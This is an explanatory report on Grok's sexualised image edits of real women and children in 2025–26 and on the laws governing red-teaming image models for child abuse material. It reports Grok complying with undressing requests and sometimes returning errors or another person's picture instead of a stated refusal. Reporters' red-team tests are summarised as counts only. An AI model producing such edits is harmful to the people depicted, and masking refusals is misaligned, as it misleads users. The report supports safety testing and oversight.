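Tests that use only written prompts can't show what an image tool will do with a photograph of a real person. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, its built-in chatbot, to edit photographs of women and children to make them appear nearly naked. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and a sister company, X Corp., runs X. Thorn's annual report has no entry on xAI's testing because xAI is not among the eleven companies it covers.

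### From a chatbot to an "Edit Image" button

The fullest public timeline is in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of a privacy investigation by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Grok began generating images in August 2024 with another firm's model, and xAI switched to its own that December. In March 2025 xAI let people on X tag the chatbot's account, @Grok, and ask for a picture, which the account posted in the same public thread. About a month later the account could also edit pictures.

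Misuse followed quickly. In May 2025, seven months before the scandal, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat found users asking Grok to undress women in photos posted on X, as Newcombe reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*. Grok rejected requests for full nudity but answered other requests with pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis.

In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving faces in edited pictures. According to Fortune (2026), it came with a "spicy mode" for adult content. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

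xAI and X Corp. told the Commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. It was hardly a company statement, since, as Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, points out, a user had prompted the chatbot to write it. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to a press report in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

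The button probably contributed to the surge, but it's hard to say how much. The Commissioner found that the problem occurred mainly through the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photos since the spring, whereas the button led to the separate website. Musk's post and seeing other people's requests may have contributed as much.

### How many images

On Friday 2 January 2026, Reuters reporters reviewed public requests made to Grok in a single ten-minute period. They counted 102 attempts to have people in photographs put into bikinis, and most of those people were young women (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026). Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

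Later estimates were much larger. A separate analysis over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, whereas the Reuters count works out at about 126 full compliances an hour. The figures differ partly because Reuters counted one kind of request on one day, while the other analysis covered a wider range of images at a busier time.

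The Commissioner also cites two estimates of the number of sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. A press estimate put it at 1.8 million, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, put it at about 3 million, including more than 23,000 showing children. The Commissioner took no position on the totals but concluded that such images were present, and the companies didn't deny this.

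Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images Grok had made, 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. That figure includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes, so it is not an estimate of how much abuse imagery Grok made.

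### Restrictions in stages

On 8 January, eleven days after the companies say they noticed the problem, xAI blocked the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people. It also limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block to the Grok chatbot inside X and to the standalone app and website.

X's public statement was narrower in places. Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* quotes the company as promising to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also said it would "geoblock" the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Users in other countries, or those who disguised their location, might still be able to generate them.

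AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in close to 10% of sampled images by 13 and 14 January, down from more than half. But Reuters got far worse results when it tested Grok directly. According to dev.ua, nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and asked for sexualised versions, and Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporter had already said the pictures would be used to humiliate the person shown.

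A second round five days later produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, according to Malwarebytes. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference of that size between two such small samples would arise by chance about one time in ten. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. When Grok did not comply, it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, The Independent reports, and otherwise gave a generic error, no answer or a picture of somebody else.

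These results don't contradict those of AI Forensics. The share of sexualised pictures on X can fall because fewer people ask for them, because only subscribers may ask, or because Grok refuses more often. Only more frequent refusals would mean that the safeguards have improved, and the reporters measured refusals directly.

In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the baseline. xAI gave no figures for the standalone service and said it had no reliable way to count harmful images there. It later stopped non-paying users from making images in the service's Imagine tab and added checks for requests to remove clothing. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes of celebrities were still on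 the platform.

### What xAI is known to have assessed

Both companies told the Commissioner that they had carried out privacy impact assessments. These are written analyses of how a product might harm people's privacy, and they can be completed without anyone trying to misuse the product.

X Corp.'s assessment covered the older image model, Aurora. The company added Grok Imagine to the assessment only in March 2026, eight months after releasing it. In the updated document, X Corp. cites the events of December as evidence that its incident response worked, but the Commissioner rejected that interpretation. X Corp. also said it had done a security assessment when it built Grok into X.

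xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It saw no need to, because the account merely gave people another way to reach existing functions. In the narrow sense that the same model draws the picture, this is true. But a picture from the standalone app stays private unless the user shares it, whereas @Grok posts it where everyone in the thread can see it, and the Commissioner considered that difference large enough to require a separate assessment.

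xAI's document did foresee that someone might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional production of sexualised fakes as a "low" risk given the existing safeguards, and it relied partly on limiting how much people could do without logging in. That is a sensible defence against a few anonymous offenders. It did little against thousands of people who made their requests in public under their own usernames.

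The safeguards included filters on requests and outputs, some of which looked for keywords such as "child". They also included lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which can't detect a picture that Grok has just made.

None of this shows whether xAI red teamed its image tools. The Commissioner's findings reported no test results and named no outside tester, but the investigation was about consent and the proper use of personal data, and it drew on the companies' written answers and public information. In June 2026 the Commissioner understood that xAI was considering "expanding" its pre-release evaluations, which suggests that it already had some. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these evaluations covered images, or whether testers tried to get the tools to undress a person in a photo.

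The lack of disclosure still counts against xAI to some degree. The Commissioner faulted both companies for failing to demonstrate that their safeguards worked, so xAI had good reason to share any good test results it had. It may have had no results or bad ones, or its lawyers may have preferred to disclose as little as possible.

### Why each change needed its own test

A text-to-image model can draw a recognisable person only if it has learned what that person looks like, which in practice mostly means celebrities. Once users can supply a photo, anyone with a picture online is at risk. A team could test thousands of written prompts about famous women and fix every failure without learning anything about how the model edits a stranger's holiday photo.

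By that standard, the button was the last of four changes that called for new tests.

| Change | Date | What a new test should have covered |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok posts pictures in public threads | March 2025 | Harm from a forbidden picture that others see at once |
| @Grok edits pictures | About April 2025 | Sexualised edits of private people's photos |
| Grok Imagine preserves faces better | July 2025 | Edits in which the victim is easier to recognise |
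| "Edit Image" button across X | December 2025 | Easy misuse of photos that other people posted |

Only two of these changes involved new image abilities. The others changed who could see the result or how much effort it took, and a company that retests only when it trains a new model would have missed them. The Tech Coalition's advice to retest after material changes would cover all four if the company considered each one material. xAI's explanation for not assessing @Grok separately suggests that it would not have considered them all material.

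Public posting also helps misuse spread, which a count of failed prompts doesn't measure. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that users had Grok edit a photo she posted on New Year's Eve to show her in a bikini. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions. Each public success showed other users that the request worked and which photo to use. A realistic test would have imitated a crowd targeting one victim, with testers building on each other's results.

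Such a test could have been small. If Grok complied with one request in five, as in the public count, 20 varied attempts would have produced at least one sexualised picture about 99% of the time. The Reuters experiment used nine people, their own photos and 98 prompts. Because the reporters were consenting adults, they didn't need the legal protection that testers want for work on child abuse imagery.

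### Too little testing, or a choice about sexual content?

The Commissioner thought that with "forethought and anticipation", the companies could have offered image editing at a similar cost and probably prevented the sexualised pictures by building in strong safeguards before the launch. The refusals by competing systems support this view, since they show that a commercial product can edit photos and still turn down requests for such pictures. xAI's first technical changes also support it, because they took less than two weeks once the company treated the matter as urgent.

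xAI and X Corp. said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised fakes of identifiable people, and blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. If that is the main explanation, red teaming is exactly the right remedy, because finding such disguised requests is what red teamers do. But many of the requests that Reuters recorded in public weren't disguised at all.

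The first argument for blaming the company's choices is that it could already have known about the problem, and a red team's report would have added one more warning to those it already had. Bellingcat's researcher described the same behaviour in May. In August, child-safety and civil-society groups wrote to xAI warning that it was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Hendrix about press interviews with roughly a dozen people who worked on training the chatbot and had seen many users request AI-generated CSAM.

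Fortune notes that Musk pitched Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards. Hendrix cites a report in The Atlantic that xAI's standing instructions to the chatbot, as updated in autumn 2025, placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. As the pictures spread, Musk answered some with laughing emojis.

Pfefferkorn doesn't think that allowing adult content is wrong in itself. She argues that many people want it, and that the difficulty for any company is to permit it without enabling non-consensual fakes or sexual images of children. On this view, xAI could have kept its spicy mode for invented adults and refused to sexualise uploaded photos. A product that permits adult content needs more testing of the line between permitted and prohibited sexual images than one that forbids them all.

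Both explanations depend on what counts as a failure. xAI's policy banned "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner", and in May 2025 Grok was already refusing requests for full nudity but agreeing to requests for lingerie. A tester who applied that policy literally might have passed an image of a woman in a transparent bikini, and would then have concluded, even after thousands of prompts, that the system was working as designed.

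The evidence suggests that xAI's choices mattered more than its testing. The company had warnings and an easy way to check them, and Grok still complied with most of the reporters' requests after widespread public criticism. Testing could still have helped if someone with the power to delay the editing feature had been required to read the results.

### Where the investigations stand

Of the main inquiries described here, only Canada's has reached findings. On 11 June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that both companies had broken privacy law and that the matter remained unresolved. The companies disagreed, and rejected a recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards were sufficient. But they agreed to provide an annual audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work, and to send the Commissioner quarterly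 reports. If the audits take place, the Commissioner will receive information that xAI has not published. The companies will presumably choose and pay the auditor, and they have not promised to make the results public.

In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include updating the risk assessment before any significant change to the service. This is close to a legal requirement to reassess the risks of each new feature, though a company might comply by updating the document without red teaming the product. Ofcom can require accurate and complete answers to its requests for information, so it could ask for test records.

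According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case is still open and Ofcom has made no provisional decision. Ofcom narrowed the case to the duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

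The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is investigating xAI as well as X. ICO (2026) announced the case on 3 February and said it would examine the safeguards in Grok's development and deployment. The ICO does not appear to have published findings. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry two weeks after the ICO's announcement. One provision it is applying requires companies to assess in advance the impact of high-risk uses of personal data.

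The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. According to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*, one question is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying features that could seriously change the platform's risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the investigation a critical stress test for that law. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

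French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored their summons to a hearing in April. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York the next day over sexualised pictures made from her photos. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California, alleging that a user had used Grok to turn pictures of them into child abuse images. The city of Baltimore also sued that month, under consumer protection law. None of these suits appears to have reached a judgment.

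The US lawsuits may eventually reveal the most about xAI's testing, though a settlement could keep all of it confidential. Each side in a US civil case can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. Some plaintiffs argue that xAI is liable for how it designed Grok and its safeguards, so what the company tested and knew before the launch would be central evidence.

### New rules on chatbots and undressing tools

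The scandal exposed a gap in British law. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI’s sexual images* reported in February that it couldn't pursue xAI over illegal images made by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part. Whether the regulator's rules applied to the same model could therefore depend on where the user typed the request. Britain acted faster against users, making it unlawful from 6 February to create sexualised images of people without their consent or to request them, as SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) explains.

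In the spring, Canadian MPs addressed the problem of bikini images by amending a criminal justice bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. They voted down a wider proposal that would have included sexualised or humiliating contexts such as transparent swimwear. Developers will have to revise their definition of a failed test to match whatever legislators decide to cover.

The European Union went furthest by changing the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved a package in June that included a ban on "nudifier" apps. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and also postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems.

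The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers both AI-generated CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban.

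*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes the condition that matters most for general-purpose tools like Grok. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without "adequate technical safeguards" against the creation of such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate unless it has tried to defeat them, so the rule gives it a reason to test and to keep the results. The strength of that reason depends on what regulators accept as proof. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

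Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess serious new risks before deploying a feature, and nearly a year after the scandal the Commission does not appear to have decided whether X did so. The new ban closes a gap because it applies to the developer of an image tool even when no social network is involved. But it will barely change how companies prepare for a launch if they expect regulators to take a year or more to ask for the test results.

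## American and British law on who may test for illegal images

The Reuters reporters who tested Grok could do so lawfully because they were adults who uploaded photographs of themselves. Nobody can give such consent for a child, so the criminal law where the test takes place determines whether a tester may try to make a model produce CSAM. American law gives such testers almost no protection. Britain has passed a law to protect some of them, but the government does not appear to have made the regulations that the law depends on.

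### No exception in US federal law

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that US federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can make CSAM. An outside testing firm has no more protection than the developer that hires it. Even NCMEC, the one group with federal authority to handle the material, may not test models. A prosecutor might decide not to charge a safety team that made an illegal image while trying to prevent others from making more, but the team can't count on that.

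Federal law provides a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This could help an employee who comes across an image by accident. But the defence does not cover production, and a test with thousands of prompts could exceed the limit within minutes.

Online services must also report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, although they don't have to search for it. The REPORT Act of May 2024 requires them to preserve what they report for a year. A developer whose red team produces an illegal image may therefore have to send the authorities evidence that its own staff made it. The Tech Coalition's reporting template lets the company explain the circumstances, but the explanation does not provide immunity.

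Some states have gone further. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM. As Mithani points out, such exceptions give no protection from the stricter federal laws, so a tester in Arkansas could still face federal charges for an image covered by the state's exception. The New York bill that OpenAI supports would have the same limitation.

### What the Stanford interviews found

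Researchers at Stanford interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM between June 2024 and February 2025. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* lists among its main findings that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models.

Only a small part of the sample could speak about this from experience. The study was largely about schools, where pupils had used "nudify" apps on pictures of their classmates. According to *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a policy brief based on the same interviews, eight interviewees came from online platforms, a group that included AI companies. The others included charity workers, academics, police officers, state legislators and victims. The researchers found most of their interviewees through existing contacts and couldn't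 interview any vendor of AI red teaming. The interviews are decent evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how many companies have cut back their tests or by how much.

The finding agrees with what Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have said publicly about legal limits on their testing. Those companies have an interest in giving this explanation because it makes thin results look unavoidable. Thorn's account is stronger evidence because the group works to protect children and makes no image generators. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming and research on particular models if it could, "but we don't", because it is so unclear which parts of the work are legally risky.

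Thorn sells child safety red teaming, so legal uncertainty has not stopped all its testing, though it presumably keeps to methods that its lawyers consider safe. Rust-Smith also said that when one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM, whereas most software teams can look at the failure, change something and try again the same day.

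Legal risk explains less about tests for non-consensual intimate images (NCII), and it doesn't explain why companies publish so little about the lawful proxy tests they run.

### A statute, a letter or an executive order

Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Mithani that the people responsible for this testing work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders do not hold back. She would prefer Congress to pass a short, narrow law that lets technology companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, a protection known as a safe harbour. Her example of a concise bill is the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

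The Justice Department could act without Congress by publishing a "comfort letter" that protects red teaming. It set a precedent in computer security in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. The threat of prosecution had for years discouraged people from reporting security holes. A president could also issue an executive order.

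Both of these would be quicker than a statute but easier to reverse. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a report that called for more research into red teaming and noted the legal barriers to doing it for CSAM. A developer needs to repeat its tests for every new model, so a promise that may last only until the next election is a poor basis for a permanent programme. A federal letter would also leave state prosecutors free to apply their own laws.

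Companies could instead negotiate private agreements with the Justice Department. Pfefferkorn objects that this doesn't scale. It would also favour developers with large legal departments, and outsiders might never learn what the government had allowed.

Pfefferkorn says the politics in Washington are awkward because some people see protection for red teamers as a favour to Big Tech, which they would rather punish. A safe harbour would benefit large developers, but it would also take away their best excuse for not testing for CSAM, because the testing would be lawful. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026.

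### Employees, contractors and everyone else

Mithani reports a fear that offenders would pose as safety workers and use a safe harbour for testers as cover for making abuse images. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors.

Investigators could check this. A man with a hard drive full of generated images could not simply call himself a researcher, because an employer or client would have to confirm it. But the law would also have to define which companies qualify. Otherwise an offender could register a company and employ himself as a tester.

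The limit would protect Google's internal teams, OpenAI's paid experts and firms such as Alice and Cinder, but not university groups, charities or journalists working without a contract. They would have to keep using harmless stand-ins, such as the children in glasses that Creţu and colleagues studied, use methods that examine a model without generating images, or ask the developer for a contract. The developer could refuse or insist on controlling the scope and publication.

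Some real cases would fall near the edge of such a rule:

- Shane Jones was a Microsoft employee, but he described his tests of Copilot Designer as personal research, and the underlying model belonged to OpenAI. His tests did not seek CSAM. If they had, his job alone might not have protected him.
- Cinder had Black Forest Labs as a client when it ran the same tests on rival companies' models. If immunity required a contract with the developer of the model under test, Cinder would have needed permission from Tencent and the others, who had little reason to give it.
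- Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still in circulation, but Stability AI says it neither released nor maintained that version. A researcher might struggle to find anyone willing to sign a contract for testing it.

A government licence would avoid these problems, because the state could approve testers the developer did not choose. Britain has adopted this approach.

### Britain's technology testing defence

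On 12 November 2025, the British government announced a plan to let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that an existing clause in the Crime and Policing Bill would have allowed the government to authorise tests for CSAM. The November amendments replaced that clause with a power that also covers extreme pornography, NCII and some other material linked to child abuse, such as advice on grooming.

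Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, said testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" because they could be prosecuted for any illegal images they created. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records his argument that a defence would help companies understand what their models can do and design them to avoid harmful results.

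The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The defence covers testing whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology could be used that way. The first kind of test would apply to an adapter built for abuse, and the second to a general-purpose image generator.

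An authorised organisation could test the UK AI Security Institute's detector on real abusive adapters under the power to investigate adapted models. The UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that the defence is meant to let relevant organisations possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as finding out what the generators can do.

Section 112 lists the crimes to which the defence can apply. The lists differ between parts of the United Kingdom, as the table shows for the main kinds of material.

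| Material | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent photographs of children, including realistic generated images | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Models made or adapted to create child abuse images | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Written guidance on abusing children | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Extreme pornography | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Intimate images of adults without consent | Creating, requesting and sharing | Disclosing or threatening to disclose | No specific offence listed |

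The differences for intimate images may reflect differences in criminal law, since a defence is needed only where the act is a crime. The defence also matters less for these images than for CSAM, because in England the offence of creating them depends on the lack of consent. A tester there can already check whether a model will undress a consenting colleague in a photograph. The defence would be useful for tests involving people whose consent is impractical to get, such as celebrities.

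The list appears to omit the offence, in a separate section of the Act, of making, adapting or supplying a tool for generating intimate images. A tester who retrained an open model to see how easily retraining removes its protection against undressing people in images might therefore not be covered by the defence. The Act gives a separate defence to people who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, which might protect a careful laboratory. Ministers can also add offences to the list.

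### Who may test, and on what conditions

The Act does not restrict authorisation to any type of organisation, or require the tester to have a contract with the developer, so it could be much better for outside testers than Pfefferkorn's suggested limit. But AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes plans to authorise only "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds that ministers could authorise people inside the Home Office or another department.

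The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation and let ministers change, suspend or withdraw it. They may require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. They may also create offences for breaking the conditions, punishable only by a fine. The government is concerned about authorised testers who seriously neglect the safety rules while handling some of the most harmful material.

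The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Home Office are to design the detailed safeguards after consulting industry, child safety groups, police and academics. The safeguards should keep illegal images from leaking, limit what testers do, and protect their wellbeing. A large developer will be able to afford fees and secure facilities more easily than a university group, so the cost of compliance could determine who applies.

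Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but will not vote on individual authorisations. The government argues that choosing a tester is essentially a contractual or regulatory matter, and that ministers may need to replace testers quickly. That is reasonable for day-to-day decisions, but the arrangement also gives ministers a great deal of control over who becomes an independent tester. Section 111 does not require them to publish the names of those they authorise, the models tested or the results, though the regulations or the conditions could. Developers can already choose which outside findings the public sees, and a licensing scheme with no publication requirement would allow the same secrecy with the state's approval.

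### A power in force without a usable defence

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed. Only the power to make regulations took effect, so testing for CSAM did not become lawful on that date. Before ministers can use the power, Part 17 requires them to lay draft regulations before Parliament and win a vote in each House.

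As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made these regulations or authorised anyone. Until it does, a company or charity that deliberately generates CSAM in a test has no protection under the new scheme. British police have separate legal protection for preventing and investigating crime, which is presumably how the unit that tested Stable Diffusion 3 could take part.

The new offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted for child abuse imagery was also not yet in force when the government's legislation website updated its text in August. It would be sensible to have the testing defence ready first. Otherwise, researchers who study these models could face a new criminal risk before ministers can protect them.

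British authorisation would have no force abroad. If an American developer sent staff to London to run tests but the images passed through its servers in the United States, a federal prosecutor would not have to respect the British defence. International companies would therefore need to keep the staff, computers and results in Britain, and would still need American legal advice.

### Permission to test, but no duty

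The main objection to the British scheme is that it is voluntary. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The companies that apply for authorisation will probably be those that already take the problem seriously. A careless company can save money by not testing and avoid creating a record of failures that might be used against it in court.

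Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed Amendment 209 to change this. It would have made risk assessments compulsory and given companies 14 days to deal with the risks they found. The National Crime Agency would have held companies outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet harms, to the same standard. In the debate of 2 March 2026, the amendment's supporters described the government's measure as "permission, not obligation", as quoted in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records another speaker's complaint that developers could release powerful models without first checking whether they could produce CSAM. The testing provisions in the final Act impose no such duty.

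A Member of Parliament also asked the government in writing about compulsory testing of generative models for CSAM, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that creating, possessing or distributing the material is already illegal. But that law doesn't require developers to check a model before releasing it.

The government's more substantial response is a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. In February 2026 it announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). Section 248 of the new Act allows ministers to do this through regulations. The regulations could require AI services to assess and reduce the risk that they will generate illegal content, and could let Ofcom fine those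 that don't. That would bring Britain close to what Kidron wanted, at least for online services. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

An "AI service" is an internet service capable of generating content. This covers ChatGPT and Grok but not an open model that someone downloads and runs at home. A company that only publishes model weights might therefore have no duty to assess its models.

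AISI says that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open models that people run on their own computers. It wants protection at other stages too, including on the websites that distribute models. This is a good reason to do more than testing, but not a reason for developers to skip the test. In August 2026 Narayan said the government would consider forcing companies to test AI before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*, although he was speaking about AI in general after a series of cybersecurity incidents.

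The government can't reasonably order companies to attempt something that remains a crime, so a duty to test directly for CSAM would have to wait for the defence. A duty to assess the risk could come sooner, because companies could begin with lawful proxies. A handful of authorised testers couldn't examine every new model and editing feature, so ministers would have to decide which releases needed a direct test.

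### Liability in Germany

A developer can risk criminal liability even if it never tests for CSAM. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a study of German law, examines hypothetical cases in which a user makes illegal images. It concludes that the people responsible for the model, including independent developers, researchers and company representatives, may be liable too. Their liability can depend on the type of image, the model's purpose and the provider's moderation policies.

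This gives German developers a reason to build safeguards and test them, but the most direct test may itself be a crime. The risk to researchers also discourages them from publishing experimental models, even when the purpose is to study safety.

### What companies can promise outside researchers

Outside researchers also risk account bans and lawsuits from the companies whose products they test, because terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two commitments.

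The proposal called for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. It also called for a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company can end an experiment without suing anyone by closing the researcher's account. To keep out people who only pretend to do research, the proposal would have independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or give those who lose their accounts a fair appeal. This would spread the power to approve testers more widely than a rule based on employment or contracts.

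Companies have only partly responded. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its protection for security researchers to include some academic work on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 the bounty firm HackerOne published a voluntary standard commitment for AI developers, who agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action against it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still described account bans and legal threats in 2026. Protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report, as Mindgard found when OpenAI answered its findings with an automated message.

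These promises could help researchers test for NCII with consenting volunteers, or run lawful proxy tests on a product already on sale. They can't make it lawful to generate CSAM, because a company can't waive the criminal law.

The British defence would protect an authorised tester from prosecution, but section 111 gives the tester no right to use anyone's product. If ministers authorised the IWF, it could download an open FLUX model and test it without asking Black Forest Labs. But it would need an account to test Google's image generator, and Google could close that account after the first few prompts.
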